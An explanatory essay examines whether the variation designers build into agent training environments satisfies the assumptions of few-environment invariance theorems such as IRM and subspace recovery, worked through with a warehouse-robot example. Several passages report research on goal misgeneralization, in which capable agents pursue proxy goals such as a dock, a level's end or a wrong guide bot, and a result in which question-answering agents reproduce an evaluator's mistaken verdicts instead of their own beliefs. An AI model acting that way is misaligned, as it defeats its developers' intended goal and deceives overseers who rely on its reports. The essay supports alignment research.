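# Whether designer-built variation in agent training environments satisfies few-environment invariance assumptions

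## What do few-environment guarantees promise about an agent's goal?

Domain generalization is the area of machine learning that studies how models can work on data from sources not seen in training, such as a diagnostic model trained on records from a few hospitals and then used in others. Theorists have proved that a learner can sometimes distinguish lasting patterns from accidental ones after seeing very few sources, provided the accidental patterns vary enough between sources. Reinforcement learning studies agents, which are programs that act, receive a numerical reward for the results, and adjust. Developers also vary the environments in which they train agents by redrawing maps, moving obstacles and changing the lighting, partly in the hope that the agent will learn the intended goal rather than one that resembles it. How far the theorems can support that hope depends on what they guarantee.

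### Invariant and spurious features

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts with the example of a classifier that must tell cows from camels. Most cow photographs show green pasture and most camel photographs show desert, so the classifier can score well by sorting green pictures from beige ones, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. The animal's shape is an invariant feature, meaning that its relation to the label is the same everywhere, including in places nobody has photographed yet. The landscape is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training pictures, but that relation can change elsewhere.

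A single set of photographs doesn't show whether shape or grass is the more reliable sign of a cow. Suppose the pictures come from two countries, and cows stand on grass in 80% of the cow pictures from one and 90% from the other. Each country is then an environment, meaning a probability distribution over data from which a researcher can draw many samples. The link between cows and grass differs between the two environments, but the link between cows and their shape is the same in both. Empirical risk minimization (ERM), the standard training method, pools all the data and minimizes the average loss, so it doesn't use this information. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the alternative that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, searches for a representation of the data on which the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment. Grass doesn't meet this condition because the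 best way to use it differs between the two countries.

How much harm pooling does depends on the data. In one toy regression, the target equals its true cause plus noise of variance *b*, and a spurious feature equals the target plus noise of variance *c*. Least squares on both features gives the spurious one a weight of *b*/(*b* + *c*). Arjovsky and colleagues set *b* to 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, with *c* at 1, which gives a weight above 0.9. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, use nearly the same problem but increase *c*. When *c* is nine times *b*, the weight falls to 0.1. They argue that large shifts between training environments can bring plain ERM close to an invariant predictor.

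### The warehouse robot

Suppose a developer trains a warehouse robot in simulation and gives it one point whenever it fetches a parcel. In every training run, the parcel lies at the loading dock under a yellow light. "Fetch the parcel" is the intended goal, the one the developer wants the robot to pursue. "Go to the dock" and "go to the light" are proxy goals. They lead to much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training, and so earn the same reward, but they lead to different behaviour in some new situations, such as when the parcel is on a shelf or the light is in the canteen.

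"Goal" here describes behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) count behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well. Their definition does not require the system to represent the goal internally or to want anything.

One generated warehouse, with its own shelves and starting point, is a level. Suppose the designer randomizes the shelves, the floor colour, the size of the parcel and the robot's starting point, and generates 10,000 levels. This is domain randomization, the standard technique for training agents in complicated settings, in which levels come from a fixed distribution whose parameters the designer chose. In the theorems' sense of the word, all 10,000 levels belong to one environment because they come from one distribution, and randomly splitting them into two halves gives two samples from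 the same environment. (Reinforcement-learning researchers often call the whole simulator "the environment", which makes the two meanings easy to confuse.) Although the levels vary in these ways, none of them gives the robot a reason to prefer the parcel to the dock.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a distinguishing level as one where an agent can pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still fall short of the best achievable intended reward by more than a set amount. For example, if the parcel is on shelf 7 and the dock is empty, a robot that seeks the dock earns nothing, while one that seeks the parcel earns a point. Whether a level is distinguishing depends on the proxy. If the light moves to shelf 7 along with the parcel, the level distinguishes parcel-seeking from dock-seeking but not from light-seeking.

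Now the robot moves to a real warehouse, where parcels are scattered around the floor. It may crash into the shelves, which is a failure of capability. Or it may steer around every obstacle, stop at the empty dock and wait. This is goal misgeneralization, in which the agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a proxy goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first empirical demonstrations. In one, a video-game agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training.

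An agent that stays capable but pursues the wrong goal can do worse than one that loses its capabilities. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. The reward was correct throughout training, and the agent learned to visit the spheres in order by following an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe that reward as it arrived. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it merely got stuck. Doing nothing or moving at random usually earns 0 or 1 in that game.

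When several goals earn the same reward, the reward does not determine which one an agent acquires. According to Shah and colleagues, that depends on chance and on inductive biases, the built-in leanings of the network and the training algorithm. These biases are hard to predict. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach an object of one fixed colour and shape, then let them choose between pairs of objects. One score per object was enough to predict which object the agents preferred in about 90% of held-out pairs, and shape tended to matter more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line and then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. A developer cannot predict from either result what the warehouse robot will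 do.

### The promise

The theorems guarantee that if the spurious features shift enough between environments, a suitable method keeps only the invariant ones. Each theorem defines "enough" differently, but they broadly require non-degenerate variation, meaning shifts that move every spurious direction, so that no combination of spurious features stays fixed. A robot can still rely on a combination of spurious features even if each one fails in some environment. For example, the parcel might lie under the light but away from the dock in one warehouse, and at the dock but away from the light in another. Each proxy fails in one warehouse, but a robot that checks the dock and then the light still finds every parcel, only a little late.

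Environment complexity is the number of training environments a method needs before it uses only invariant features. Arjovsky and colleagues' linear theorem for IRM requires a number of environments that grows in proportion to the size of the representation, though two were often sufficient in their experiments. In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) studied a model in which the spurious features have many dimensions. They found that when there are no more environments than spurious dimensions, a classifier that does well in training can be no better than chance once the spurious relation reverses, and IRM can rely on spurious features alone. In each round, their own method takes a few new environments and keeps only the directions along which the data vary in the same way in all of them. A spurious direction that happens to match in one round is unlikely to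 match in the next, so the number of environments needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions.

In *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) reduced the number of environments needed to two. In their model, the invariant features contribute the same covariance (the pattern of joint variation among the inputs) in every environment, while the spurious features contribute a pattern whose strength differs. Subtracting one environment's covariance from the other's cancels the invariant part, and the remainder identifies the spurious directions. With 1,000 spurious dimensions, IRM would need 1,001 environments in this model, while the subtraction needs two, provided that the spurious variances differ between them. Both papers assume unlimited samples from each environment, so only the number of environments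 is limited.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume less structure and prove a weaker guarantee. They assume only that some single predictor performs acceptably in every environment of a family, and they work out how many environments a learner must draw at random from that family to perform acceptably in nearly all the others. Because the guarantee concerns new environments from the same family, a dock-seeking robot fully satisfies it if every warehouse in the family keeps its parcels at the dock.

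The stronger results appeal to people worried about goals because nobody has to list the proxies. Langosco and colleagues warn that if complex tasks are rife with proxies, the objectives of trained systems may be very hard to predict, and even the toy warehouse has plenty. The robot might head for the end of the widest aisle, the most worn patch of floor, or the spot nearest the outer door. A developer who tested only for the dock and the light would miss these. Under a few-environment guarantee, the developer would have to make the environments differ in the right way, and the method would then discard whatever failed to hold across them, even if nobody had thought of it.

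But the theorems are about prediction, specifically classification and regression, where a fixed dataset comes with labels and the learner's output doesn't influence what it sees next. Applying them to the robot means replacing the label with reward, the predictor with the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), and the dataset with a distribution of levels. This is an analogy that needs testing. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020) turned it into an algorithm in *Invariant Policy Optimization*. They trained agents to find a representation on which a single policy is optimal in all training domains, and reported better generalization on control problems, grid worlds and a door-opening robot. According to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* (2023), early attempts such as this came without theoretical guarantees for generalization. A 2023 proof shows that learning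 invariant policies is optimal in the worst case, but only under an assumption of full invariance that may be too restrictive in practice.

### Three questions to keep apart

Whether a given training set-up justifies any of this confidence depends on the answers to three questions. The questions are easy to confuse because a robot parked at an empty dock looks the same whichever one has the bad answer.

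The variation in the 10,000 levels above does not separate the goals at all, and more levels of the same kind would not help. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call training ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under every training distribution. They prove that when training is ambiguous and the two goals diverge badly enough elsewhere, a training strategy that may output any fully capable agent may output one that pursues the wrong goal there. The result does not establish how likely this is. A method that happens to be biased towards parcels could still produce an agent with the right goal, but nothing in the reward would have made it do so.

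Suppose the developer does add levels with the parcel on a shelf, one in every thousand. A dock-seeking robot loses at most a thousandth of the average reward, so a training run that stops slightly short of the optimum may never correct it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that approximately maximizing average reward permits this outcome when distinguishing levels are rare enough. They also prove that the outcome is excluded under a different objective, in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. The invariance methods also need to know which environment each sample came from, and a developer who combines all levels into one stream loses that information.

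Finally, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward favors the intended goal in levels where the goals call for different behavior, but they concede that real reward functions may be wrong in just such corner cases. For example, the robot might earn its point when a pressure plate in the dock floor registers a robot's weight. The plate is then the grader, meaning whatever program, model or person assigns the reward. As long as every parcel lies at the dock, the plate rewards the behavior the developer wants. Once the parcel moves to shelf 7, the plate still rewards standing at the dock, so each added level of this kind further trains the robot to pursue the wrong goal.

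Friedl and colleagues prove a version of this for agents that answer questions. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent reproduces the evaluator's verdicts instead of reporting its own beliefs. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training strategy with no preference among capable agents may still produce the same result.

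## What must the variation look like for the guarantees to hold?

Most of the theorems about how many environments are needed use the same simple model of how data arise, or a close variant. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski introduced it in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) to find out when IRM works. The model is much simpler than a warehouse, but it shows exactly which variation is enough, and small cases can be worked out with arithmetic alone.

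### The data model

Suppose the warehouse robot has a camera and must predict whether a given spot holds a parcel. The label is +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and each label has the same probability in every environment. The invariant features, such as a score for how parcel-like the shape on the spot is, follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Its mean is a fixed value for spots with a parcel and the negative of that value for empty spots. These means and the variance are the same in every environment.

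The spurious features also follow a Gaussian, with mean *m* for parcel spots, −*m* for empty spots, and variance *v*, but each environment has its own *m* and *v*. Suppose there are two spurious features, a dock score that is high near the loading dock and a light score that is high under the yellow light. In an environment with *m* = (1, 0), parcels tend to lie near the dock, and the light score carries no information about where they are. All spurious features share the same *v*, so a larger *v* makes all of them noisier.

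The learner receives only a linear mixture of these features, such as pixels that respond to both shape and light. The mixture is the same in every environment and loses no information. Each sample is labeled with its environment, and the learner has infinitely many samples from each one, so only the number and variety of the environments can limit what it learns.

For a feature with mean ±*m* and variance *v*, the best linear classifier uses a weight of 2*m*/*v*. The shape score's best weight is therefore the same in every environment, while the best weight for the dock score changes unless *m* and *v* change in proportion. The learner is supposed to find the optimal invariant predictor, which gives the shape score its best weight and ignores the dock and the light. In training, this predictor is less accurate than one that also uses the spurious features, so ordinary loss minimization does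 not favor it.

### Conditions on the means

Arjovsky and colleagues proved the first environment count for IRM, using a linear regression model without assuming Gaussian data. Let *d* be the number of input dimensions and *r* the rank of the learned representation, which is the number of independent directions it keeps. Their condition, "linear general position of degree *r*", requires more than *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* environments. It also requires that, for every non-zero vector *x*, the vectors E[*XX*ᵀ]*x* − E[*X*ε], one per environment, span more than *d* − *r* dimensions, where *X* is the input and ε is the noise in the target.

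The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a representation of rank *r* supports a predictor that is optimal in every training environment but isn't the invariant one. The representation discards *d* − *r* directions, and in each environment the predictor's remaining error must lie entirely in those directions, since otherwise the classifier could use it to improve. But the condition makes these errors span more than *d* − *r* dimensions, which is a contradiction.

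With ten input dimensions, the theorem requires more than seven environments for a representation of rank 5 and more than 19 for one of rank 1. For a 10,000-pixel image and a representation of rank 10, it requires more than 10,990, even if only a handful of features generated the image. Rosenfeld and colleagues object to this dependence on input size and point out that the theorem doesn't establish which rank IRM will choose.

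In their own theorem, the number of environments needed depends only on the number of spurious dimensions, *s*. With more than *s* environments and some non-degeneracy conditions, every linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint leads to a predictor that uses only invariant features. With *s* environments or fewer, and linearly independent means, some representation that includes spurious features satisfies the constraint and achieves a lower loss than the optimal invariant predictor. In that case, even a perfect solution to IRM's optimization problem is not the optimal invariant predictor.

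An example with two environments and two spurious features shows why. Suppose the dock and the light have means (1, 0) and variance 1 in the first environment, and means (0, 1) and variance 3 in the second. Both features change a great deal. But the combination "dock plus three times light" has mean 1 and variance 10 in the first environment, and mean 3 and variance 30 in the second, so its best weight is 0.2 in both. IRM can't distinguish it from an invariant feature. In general, the misleading combination needs a mean proportional to its variance in every environment. That gives one equation per environment with *s* weights to choose, so a solution always exists with up to *s* environments and independent means.

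Rosenfeld and colleagues tested this with three invariant and six spurious dimensions. A classifier could reach 71.9% accuracy using the invariant features, and 99.8% using the spurious ones as long as the training correlations held. With up to six environments, IRM behaved much like ERM and failed badly once the spurious correlations reversed. With more than six, it came close to the optimal invariant predictor, but it still often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the researchers carefully tuned the penalty and learning rate.

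Wang and colleagues' invariant-feature subspace recovery method, ISR-Mean, is more direct and avoids IRM's difficult optimization. It computes the average input for positive examples in each environment, subtracts the overall average of these, and looks for directions in which no differences remain. Invariant features contribute the same amount to every environment's average, so the subtraction removes them. If the means of the spurious features differ across environments in every spurious direction, only the invariant directions show no differences, and ordinary training on those directions gives the optimal invariant predictor.

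The condition for this is that the means are affinely independent, which means that none lies on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface through the others. For example, three points in a plane are affinely independent if they don't lie on one line. At least *s* + 1 environments are necessary. If there are more, at most *s* + 1 of the means can be affinely independent, but the proof needs only that many.

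The count is this high partly because the model assumes that the two classes have mirror-image means. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption and lets each class have its own spurious mean. Each environment after the first then provides one new shift per class, so with *k* classes the number needed falls to *s*/*k*, rounded up, plus one. For a yes-or-no label and 1,000 spurious dimensions, that is 501 environments instead of 1,001. Together, the shifts must still cover every spurious direction.

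### Three warehouses

In this example, one feature is invariant, the shape score, which has mean 1 and variance 1. The other features are the dock and light scores, and three designers each build three warehouses.

One designer lets the dock and the light vary separately and gets spurious means of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Subtracting their average, (2/3, 2/3), leaves (1/3, −2/3), (−2/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/3), which span the whole plane. The variance of the three means is 1/3 along "dock minus light", 1/9 along "dock plus light", and 0 along the shape score. ISR-Mean correctly keeps the shape score, the only direction with zero variance.

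Another designer always puts the parcels by the dock and varies only the light, which gives (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2). After subtraction, the dock score is 0 in every environment, just like the shape score, so ISR-Mean discards the light but can't distinguish the dock from the shape. If the designer sets it to return one invariant feature, it may return the dock, the shape or any mixture of the two. If it keeps both, and the dock score also has variance 1, the classifier is right about 92% of the time in training, compared with 84% for shape alone. In a new warehouse where the dock score's mean is −1 instead of 1, the two features cancel out and the classifier's accuracy falls to 50%.

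The last designer varies the two factors together. As parcels move away from the dock, they move under the light, so the means are (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Each factor on its own varies from 0 to 1, but "dock plus light" is 1 in all three warehouses, and ISR-Mean can keep that sum as an invariant feature. However many warehouses the designer adds on the same line, such as (0.25, 0.75) or (2, −1), the sum will still be 1. A single warehouse off the line, such as (1, 1), would solve the problem.

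So the number of environments matters much less than where their means lie. The invariant feature's mean must also stay the same across environments. Suppose the designer with the good means (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) also uses larger parcels in the third warehouse, which raises the shape score's mean there from 1 to 1.5. The only direction whose mean stays fixed is now "twice shape minus dock minus light", which equals 1 in all three warehouses, so ISR-Mean returns that direction. A designer who randomizes everything can therefore break the guarantee by changing the mean of the feature the learner was supposed to keep.

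### When changes in variance help

ISR-Cov, Wang and colleagues' two-environment covariance subtraction, requires only that the spurious variances differ between environments, with no condition on the means. If the spurious variance is 1 in one warehouse and 2 in another, the subtraction leaves 1 for the dock, 1 for the light and 0 for the shape. The method therefore works for both the designer who fixed the dock and the designer who tied it to the light, although neither changed the pattern of the means.

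IRM can also benefit, because its constraint depends on the ratio of mean to variance. With the dock fixed and variances of 1, 1 and 2, the dock score's best weight is 2 in two warehouses and 1 in the third, so IRM no longer accepts the score. But variances of 1, 2 and 3 don't help, because "dock plus light" then has means of 1, 2 and 3 and variances of 2, 4 and 6. Its best weight is 1 in all three warehouses, so IRM accepts it.

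The table below gives the features each method can keep in the three designs.

| Spurious means | ISR-Mean, any variances | IRM, variances 1, 1, 1 | IRM, variances 1, 1, 2 | ISR-Cov, variances 1, 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) | shape only | shape only | shape, and dock plus light | shape only |
| (1, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2) | shape and dock | shape and dock | shape only | shape only |
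| (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) | shape, and dock plus light | shape, and dock plus light | shape only | shape only |

IRM's failure with the good means is odd, because three environments should be enough for two spurious dimensions by the count above. But in the third warehouse, the mean of "dock plus light" doubles from 1 to 2 and its variance doubles too, so its best weight doesn't change.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' second non-degeneracy condition, which concerns variances, explains this. It requires a ratio calculated from the means and variances to differ between at least two environments. With exactly *s* + 1 environments, there is only one linear relation among the means, and the ratio is the same for every environment, so the condition can't hold. If all the variances are equal, *s* + 1 affinely independent means are still enough for IRM. If the variances differ, it is safe to count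 the variance as one more coordinate of each environment and require *s* + 2 affinely independent points. The difference is small, and an optimizer may well miss an isolated misleading solution. (Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest this is why IRM sometimes succeeded with only six environments in their experiment.) But it means changing the variances can hurt IRM as well as help it.

The benefit of changing variances also depends on the assumption that *v* applies to every spurious feature at once. Suppose the designer who fixed the dock makes only the light noisier. The subtraction then leaves 0 for the dock, so the dock looks invariant again. The designer with the tied factors has a similar problem if the added noise subtracts from the dock score exactly what it adds to the light score, because the variance of their sum doesn't change. In both cases, the added noise helps only if it changes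 the variance along the direction that the means left fixed.

People who build environments may not vary the noise at all. Wang and colleagues tested their methods on a standard set of synthetic problems for invariant learning. In one, the spurious means differed between environments but the standard deviation was always 0.1, so ISR-Cov had no difference in variance to use. The researchers had to write a variant in which the standard deviation differed, and on that variant ISR-Cov matched the ideal predictor with two or more environments.

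### Fresh environments in every round

Chen and colleagues replace the single variance *v*, which is a strong assumption, with a full covariance matrix for each environment's spurious features. This matrix is the sum of two parts. The first can be any covariance matrix of bounded size, even one chosen by an adversary. The second is a random matrix *GG*ᵀ, where *G* is a square matrix of independent standard Gaussian entries, drawn afresh for each environment. This random part adds variance in every spurious direction. The theorem for iterative feature matching needs no condition on the means.

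Matching alone can keep a combination of spurious features even when each one varies between environments. For example, if the dock score has variance 1 and the light score has variance 2 in one warehouse, and these values are swapped in another, the variance of "dock plus light" is 3 in both. A method that keeps whatever matches will therefore keep the sum. With hundreds of spurious features, there are many more such coincidences. Chen and colleagues estimate that a method that matches all environments at once needs more than *d*/*r* environments, where *r* is now the number of invariant dimensions.

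Their algorithm divides the environments into groups and uses one group per round.

1. It looks for the largest set of directions along which the data vary in the same way in every environment of the group. The invariant directions always qualify, and the search for the largest set ensures that the algorithm keeps them.
2. Some spurious directions survive by coincidence, but only a limited number. Each extra environment adds equations that the survivors must satisfy, and with *n* environments in the group, at most about *s*/*n* spurious directions can satisfy them all. A modest group is enough to remove half.
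3. The algorithm discards everything else and turns to a new group. The survivors have already passed the test in the old group, so repeating it there would remove nothing. But the random matrices in the new group are independent of the old ones and hence of the choice of survivors. To the new group, the survivors are just some fixed set of directions, and its random perturbations reach them as they would any others.
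4. The problem is now the same as before with half as many spurious dimensions, so the next round halves them again.

From 1,024 spurious dimensions, it takes about ten halvings to get down to one, and three environments are enough to remove the last one or two. This is why the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of *s*. (The number of environments per round also contains logarithmic factors, so the total is a little larger than the headline suggests.)

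Independence is essential in step 3. Suppose a designer builds the next group of warehouses from the same template, in which any increase in the dock score's variance lowers the light score's variance by the same amount. A new warehouse might have variances of 1.5 and 1.5. "Dock plus light" again has variance 3, so neither this round nor any later round from the template rules it out. If the designer instead draws the two variances independently and gets 1.3 and 2.9, the sum has variance 4.2, which no longer matches the earlier warehouses. The designer's own choices don't have to be random, provided that enough independent noise is added in every spurious direction.

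It is less clear whether the groups must be separate in practice. Chen and colleagues added noise to images of handwritten digits that predicted the digit in training but not in testing, and trained three-layer networks on 12 environments. ERM and IRM both reached about 56% accuracy. Matching a different group of environments at each layer reached 75.5%, and matching all the environments at every layer reached 77.9%. So reusing environments didn't reduce accuracy in this experiment, even though the proof requires separate groups.

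For the two warehouses whose dock and light scores swapped variances, plain subtraction would have worked better than matching. It leaves +1 for the dock, −1 for the light and 0 for the shape, which identifies both spurious features at once. Chen and colleagues describe this method in an appendix and prove that it needs only two environments even under their own assumptions. But they call it "extremely brittle" and say it depends on the data model and doesn't extend to other settings, whereas feature matching can work with neural networks and realistic data.

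The subtraction relies on the invariant part cancelling exactly, which requires the same invariant covariance in both environments, a linear mixture, and in principle unlimited data. Suppose the spurious variances are 1 and 1.1, and the shape score has variance 1 in both environments. With 200 samples from each, sampling error alone typically produces a difference of about 0.14 between the environments in the shape score's estimated variance, which is larger than the real difference of 0.1 in the spurious variances. Wang and colleagues combine many pairs of environments to reduce this problem.

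They were also more optimistic about the method, since ISR-Cov is essentially the same idea. They applied it to the last layer of trained networks on Waterbirds, a set of pictures where waterbirds usually appear over water and landbirds over land. For an ERM-trained network, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 63% to 82%. On features from CLIP, a pretrained vision model, it rose only from 53% to 56%, while ISR-Mean reached 72%. The method can evidently work when the theorem's assumptions don't hold, but a developer can't use the theorem to predict when it will.

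### Does "measure zero" settle the matter?

A common defence of these conditions is that they almost always hold. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, however the inputs correlate with the noise in the target, the sets of second-moment matrices E[*XX*ᵀ] that violate general position have measure zero. Rosenfeld and colleagues say the same of the environment parameters that violate their conditions, "under any absolutely continuous density". (At exactly *s* + 1 environments this can't be right for their variance condition, as shown above, but the argument works for the means.)

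A set has measure zero if it takes up no volume, as a line takes up no area in a plane. If we draw three spurious means at random from a smooth distribution over the plane, the probability that the third lands exactly on the line through the first two is zero. The bad designs above therefore look extremely unlikely to arise by chance.

A designer's choices can make degenerate sets of warehouses certain, even though such sets have probability zero under the theorem's premise. A designer who always puts parcels by the dock draws only from the line where the dock score is 1. The light may vary randomly along that line, with a smooth density, but every set of three warehouses is still degenerate. The same is true if the designer ties the light to the dock, because all the warehouses then lie on the line where the two scores add up to 1. The theorem's premise is a density over all the spurious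 directions, and these designers have a density over only one.

Choosing from a short list of settings causes a milder problem. Suppose each warehouse has a dock score and a light score, each either 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely. Three random warehouses are affinely independent only if their combinations are all different, which happens 3/8 of the time. With eight warehouses, the chance that no three are affinely independent is about 2%. More environments help here because the four combinations don't all lie on one line.

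A designer doesn't necessarily need a separate control for every spurious feature. For example, one dial could set the dock score to *t* and the light score to *t*². Settings of 0, 1 and 2 give means of (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 4), which don't lie on a line, so ISR-Mean would succeed. A dial that moves both scores in proportion would never produce enough variation, however many settings the designer tried. The variation is insufficient if all the means lie on some flat surface, which is a line when there are two features. This always happens when no dial affects one of the features, even one nobody thought of, such as the worn patch of floor in front of the dock.

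The exact condition may hold by too small a margin to be useful. With means of (1, 0), (1.01, 1) and (1, 2), the three points are affinely independent, and the theorem guarantees success with infinite data. But the mean dock score has moved by only 0.01. If the score's variance is 1, it takes 10,000 parcels per warehouse to reduce the standard error of the mean to 0.01, and considerably more to detect the movement reliably. The measure-zero argument rules out exact degeneracy but doesn't limit how close to it a design can come.

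A developer can't rely on detecting the mistake from the data either. ISR and iterative feature matching both take the number of invariant dimensions as an input. In principle, a developer who doesn't know this number could run ISR-Mean and count the directions that didn't move. In the design with the fixed dock, that count is two. A warehouse with two invariant features and one spurious feature would produce the same training data, and therefore the same count.

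## Does reinforcement learning fit the setting of the theorems?

The robot's camera only had to predict whether a spot held a parcel, and every training sample included the right answer. The robot itself has to act without being told the correct actions. To apply the theorems to it, we first have to specify what corresponds to the label, the features and the environments.

### Labels, features and environments

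In place of the label, reinforcement learning uses the return, which is the total reward from now until the end of the run. The robot earns a reward of one point when it fetches the parcel, but it couldn't plan a route by considering only the next moment's reward. Predicting the return takes more features than predicting the reward. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward, but predicting the return also takes their velocities, which determine the next position and angle.

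The return also depends on what the robot does later. A competent robot next to the parcel usually earns a point, while one that still drives at random does so much less often. The relation between "next to the parcel" and the return therefore changes during training even if the warehouses stay the same. The immediate reward and the way each state leads to the next are safer places to look for invariance, because neither depends on the policy once the action is given.

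The features are whatever the policy responds to in its camera images and sensor readings. They can include the robot's memories and the effects of its own actions, and the theorems' data model has no counterpart for either. An environment is a distribution over levels, and mistakes in counting environments most often come from getting this definition wrong.

### 100,000 levels, one environment

According to *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in almost all benchmarks for generalization, a "context", such as a random seed or a list of parameters, fixes everything about a level, and a distribution over contexts determines which levels the agent meets. In Procgen, a set of video games with generated levels, the standard protocol is to train on 200 levels of a game and test on the full range of levels from the same generator. Success on that test shows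 that the agent can handle new levels drawn from the same distribution as its training levels.

The same goes for the warehouse. If its generator puts the parcel at the dock with probability 0.9, 100,000 levels are still one environment. Another 100,000 would give a more precise estimate of the 0.9, but they wouldn't show which features keep their relation to the reward when that probability changes. To get several environments, the developer has to change the distribution, for example by generating three batches with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and record which batch each level came from. If the generator instead picks one of the three probabilities with equal chance for each level and discards the choice, the developer has only one environment, with a probability of 0.6.

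The robot can run the same level thousands of times, so a developer could count each level as a separate environment. That gives 100,000 environments, but the larger number helps only with features that differ between levels. If the parcel lies at the dock in every level, the link between parcel and dock looks invariant across all 100,000.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) show in *ZIN* why the record of batches matters. In their example, the label and two features each have two possible values. In the first case, the first feature matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while the second matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other, so the first feature is invariant. In the second case, the second feature matches the label 85% of the time in both environments, while the first matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other, so the second feature is invariant.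 When the environments are pooled in equal parts, the two cases produce exactly the same data, so no learner can tell from the pool which feature to keep. Lin and colleagues prove that a rival explanation of this kind exists for any pooled dataset in their setting.

They also tested this on two versions of a coloured handwritten digits dataset, one in which shape was invariant and one in which colour was. IRM received the environment labels and, after the spurious relation reversed, scored 66% on the first version and 85% on the second. A method meant to infer the environments from pooled data scored 67% and 18%. It worked only when its built-in assumption about which feature was spurious was correct.

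### The agent chooses its own data

An agent's training data depend on the routes it takes, unlike a classifier's dataset, which exists before training starts. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) found that this can create spurious features that no designer put there, an effect they call policy confounding. In their T-shaped maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must reach the goal of that colour at the far end. Once it has learned to take the upper path for green and the lower one for purple, its location reveals which signal it saw, so it no longer needs to remember the signal. When the researchers added a patch of ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other, it could no longer choose the correct goal. Suau and colleagues contrast policy confounding with the experiments by Langosco and colleagues, who deliberately built the misleading correlation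 into the levels.

So what the agent sees depends on both the generator and the policy, and one generator can supply a different environment for each policy. Tomar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Invariant State Abstractions for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, count each policy as an environment and look for the variables that keep predicting the next state as the policy changes. An agent that is still learning then provides some of the variation without any work from the designer. But a policy can vary only what its actions influence. If no warehouse ever has a parcel on a shelf, the robot can't learn what such a parcel is worth, however it drives.

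This free variation also shrinks as the agent settles into a routine. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) proposes training on the advantage as a partial remedy. The advantage is how much better an action turned out than the agent's average from what it takes to be the same state. Training on it gives more weight to rare situations, and in three simple environments it produced agents that coped with being moved off their usual path. It can't be a complete remedy, because the agents that failed on the ice had trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that normally uses the advantage.

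The robot also observes only the reward for the action it took. Suppose the parcel is on shelf 7 in a tenth of the levels. A robot that always drives to the dock earns nothing in those levels. Those failures are evidence against driving to the dock, but the robot gets no evidence in favour of going to the parcel until it explores enough to find it. The generator can therefore produce informative levels while the agent's data still lack the informative events, such as reaching the parcel.

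### Block MDPs

Zhang and colleagues come closest to formally connecting the theorems to agents. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of an agent whose next state depends only on its current state and action. In a block MDP, the agent sees an observation generated by the state instead of the state itself, and no two states generate the same observation. Zhang and colleagues consider a family of environments that have the same hidden states, rewards and effects of actions, and differ only in how the states look. A dishwashing robot faces such a family if its kitchens differ only in their wallpaper.

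The theorems assume that the observation is a list of variables and that each environment arises from an intervention on one of them, which either fixes its value or changes its distribution. The intervention must not touch any causal ancestor of the reward, meaning any variable that affects the reward directly or through later states. For example, a developer training a warehouse robot could change the colour of the light. Making the parcels heavier would break the assumption, because weight affects how the robot moves and therefore when it earns its reward.

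Their main theorem is that a representation made up of the reward's causal ancestors preserves the rewards and dynamics in every environment of the family, including unseen ones. A separate result, on learning this representation from data, assumes that the rewards and dynamics are linear and that the training interventions are rich enough to identify the causes of each relevant variable. The algorithm searches for variables that predict the reward in the same way in all environments, then for variables that predict those, and so on until it finds no new ones. It needs stored experience labeled by environment. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, so for images the researchers use a neural network version that lacks the same guarantee.

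Zhang and colleagues also prove a converse. If a variable has the same value in every training environment, a representation that includes it can pass every test in training but fail when the variable changes later. The position and colour of a yellow light are such variables if they stay the same throughout training.

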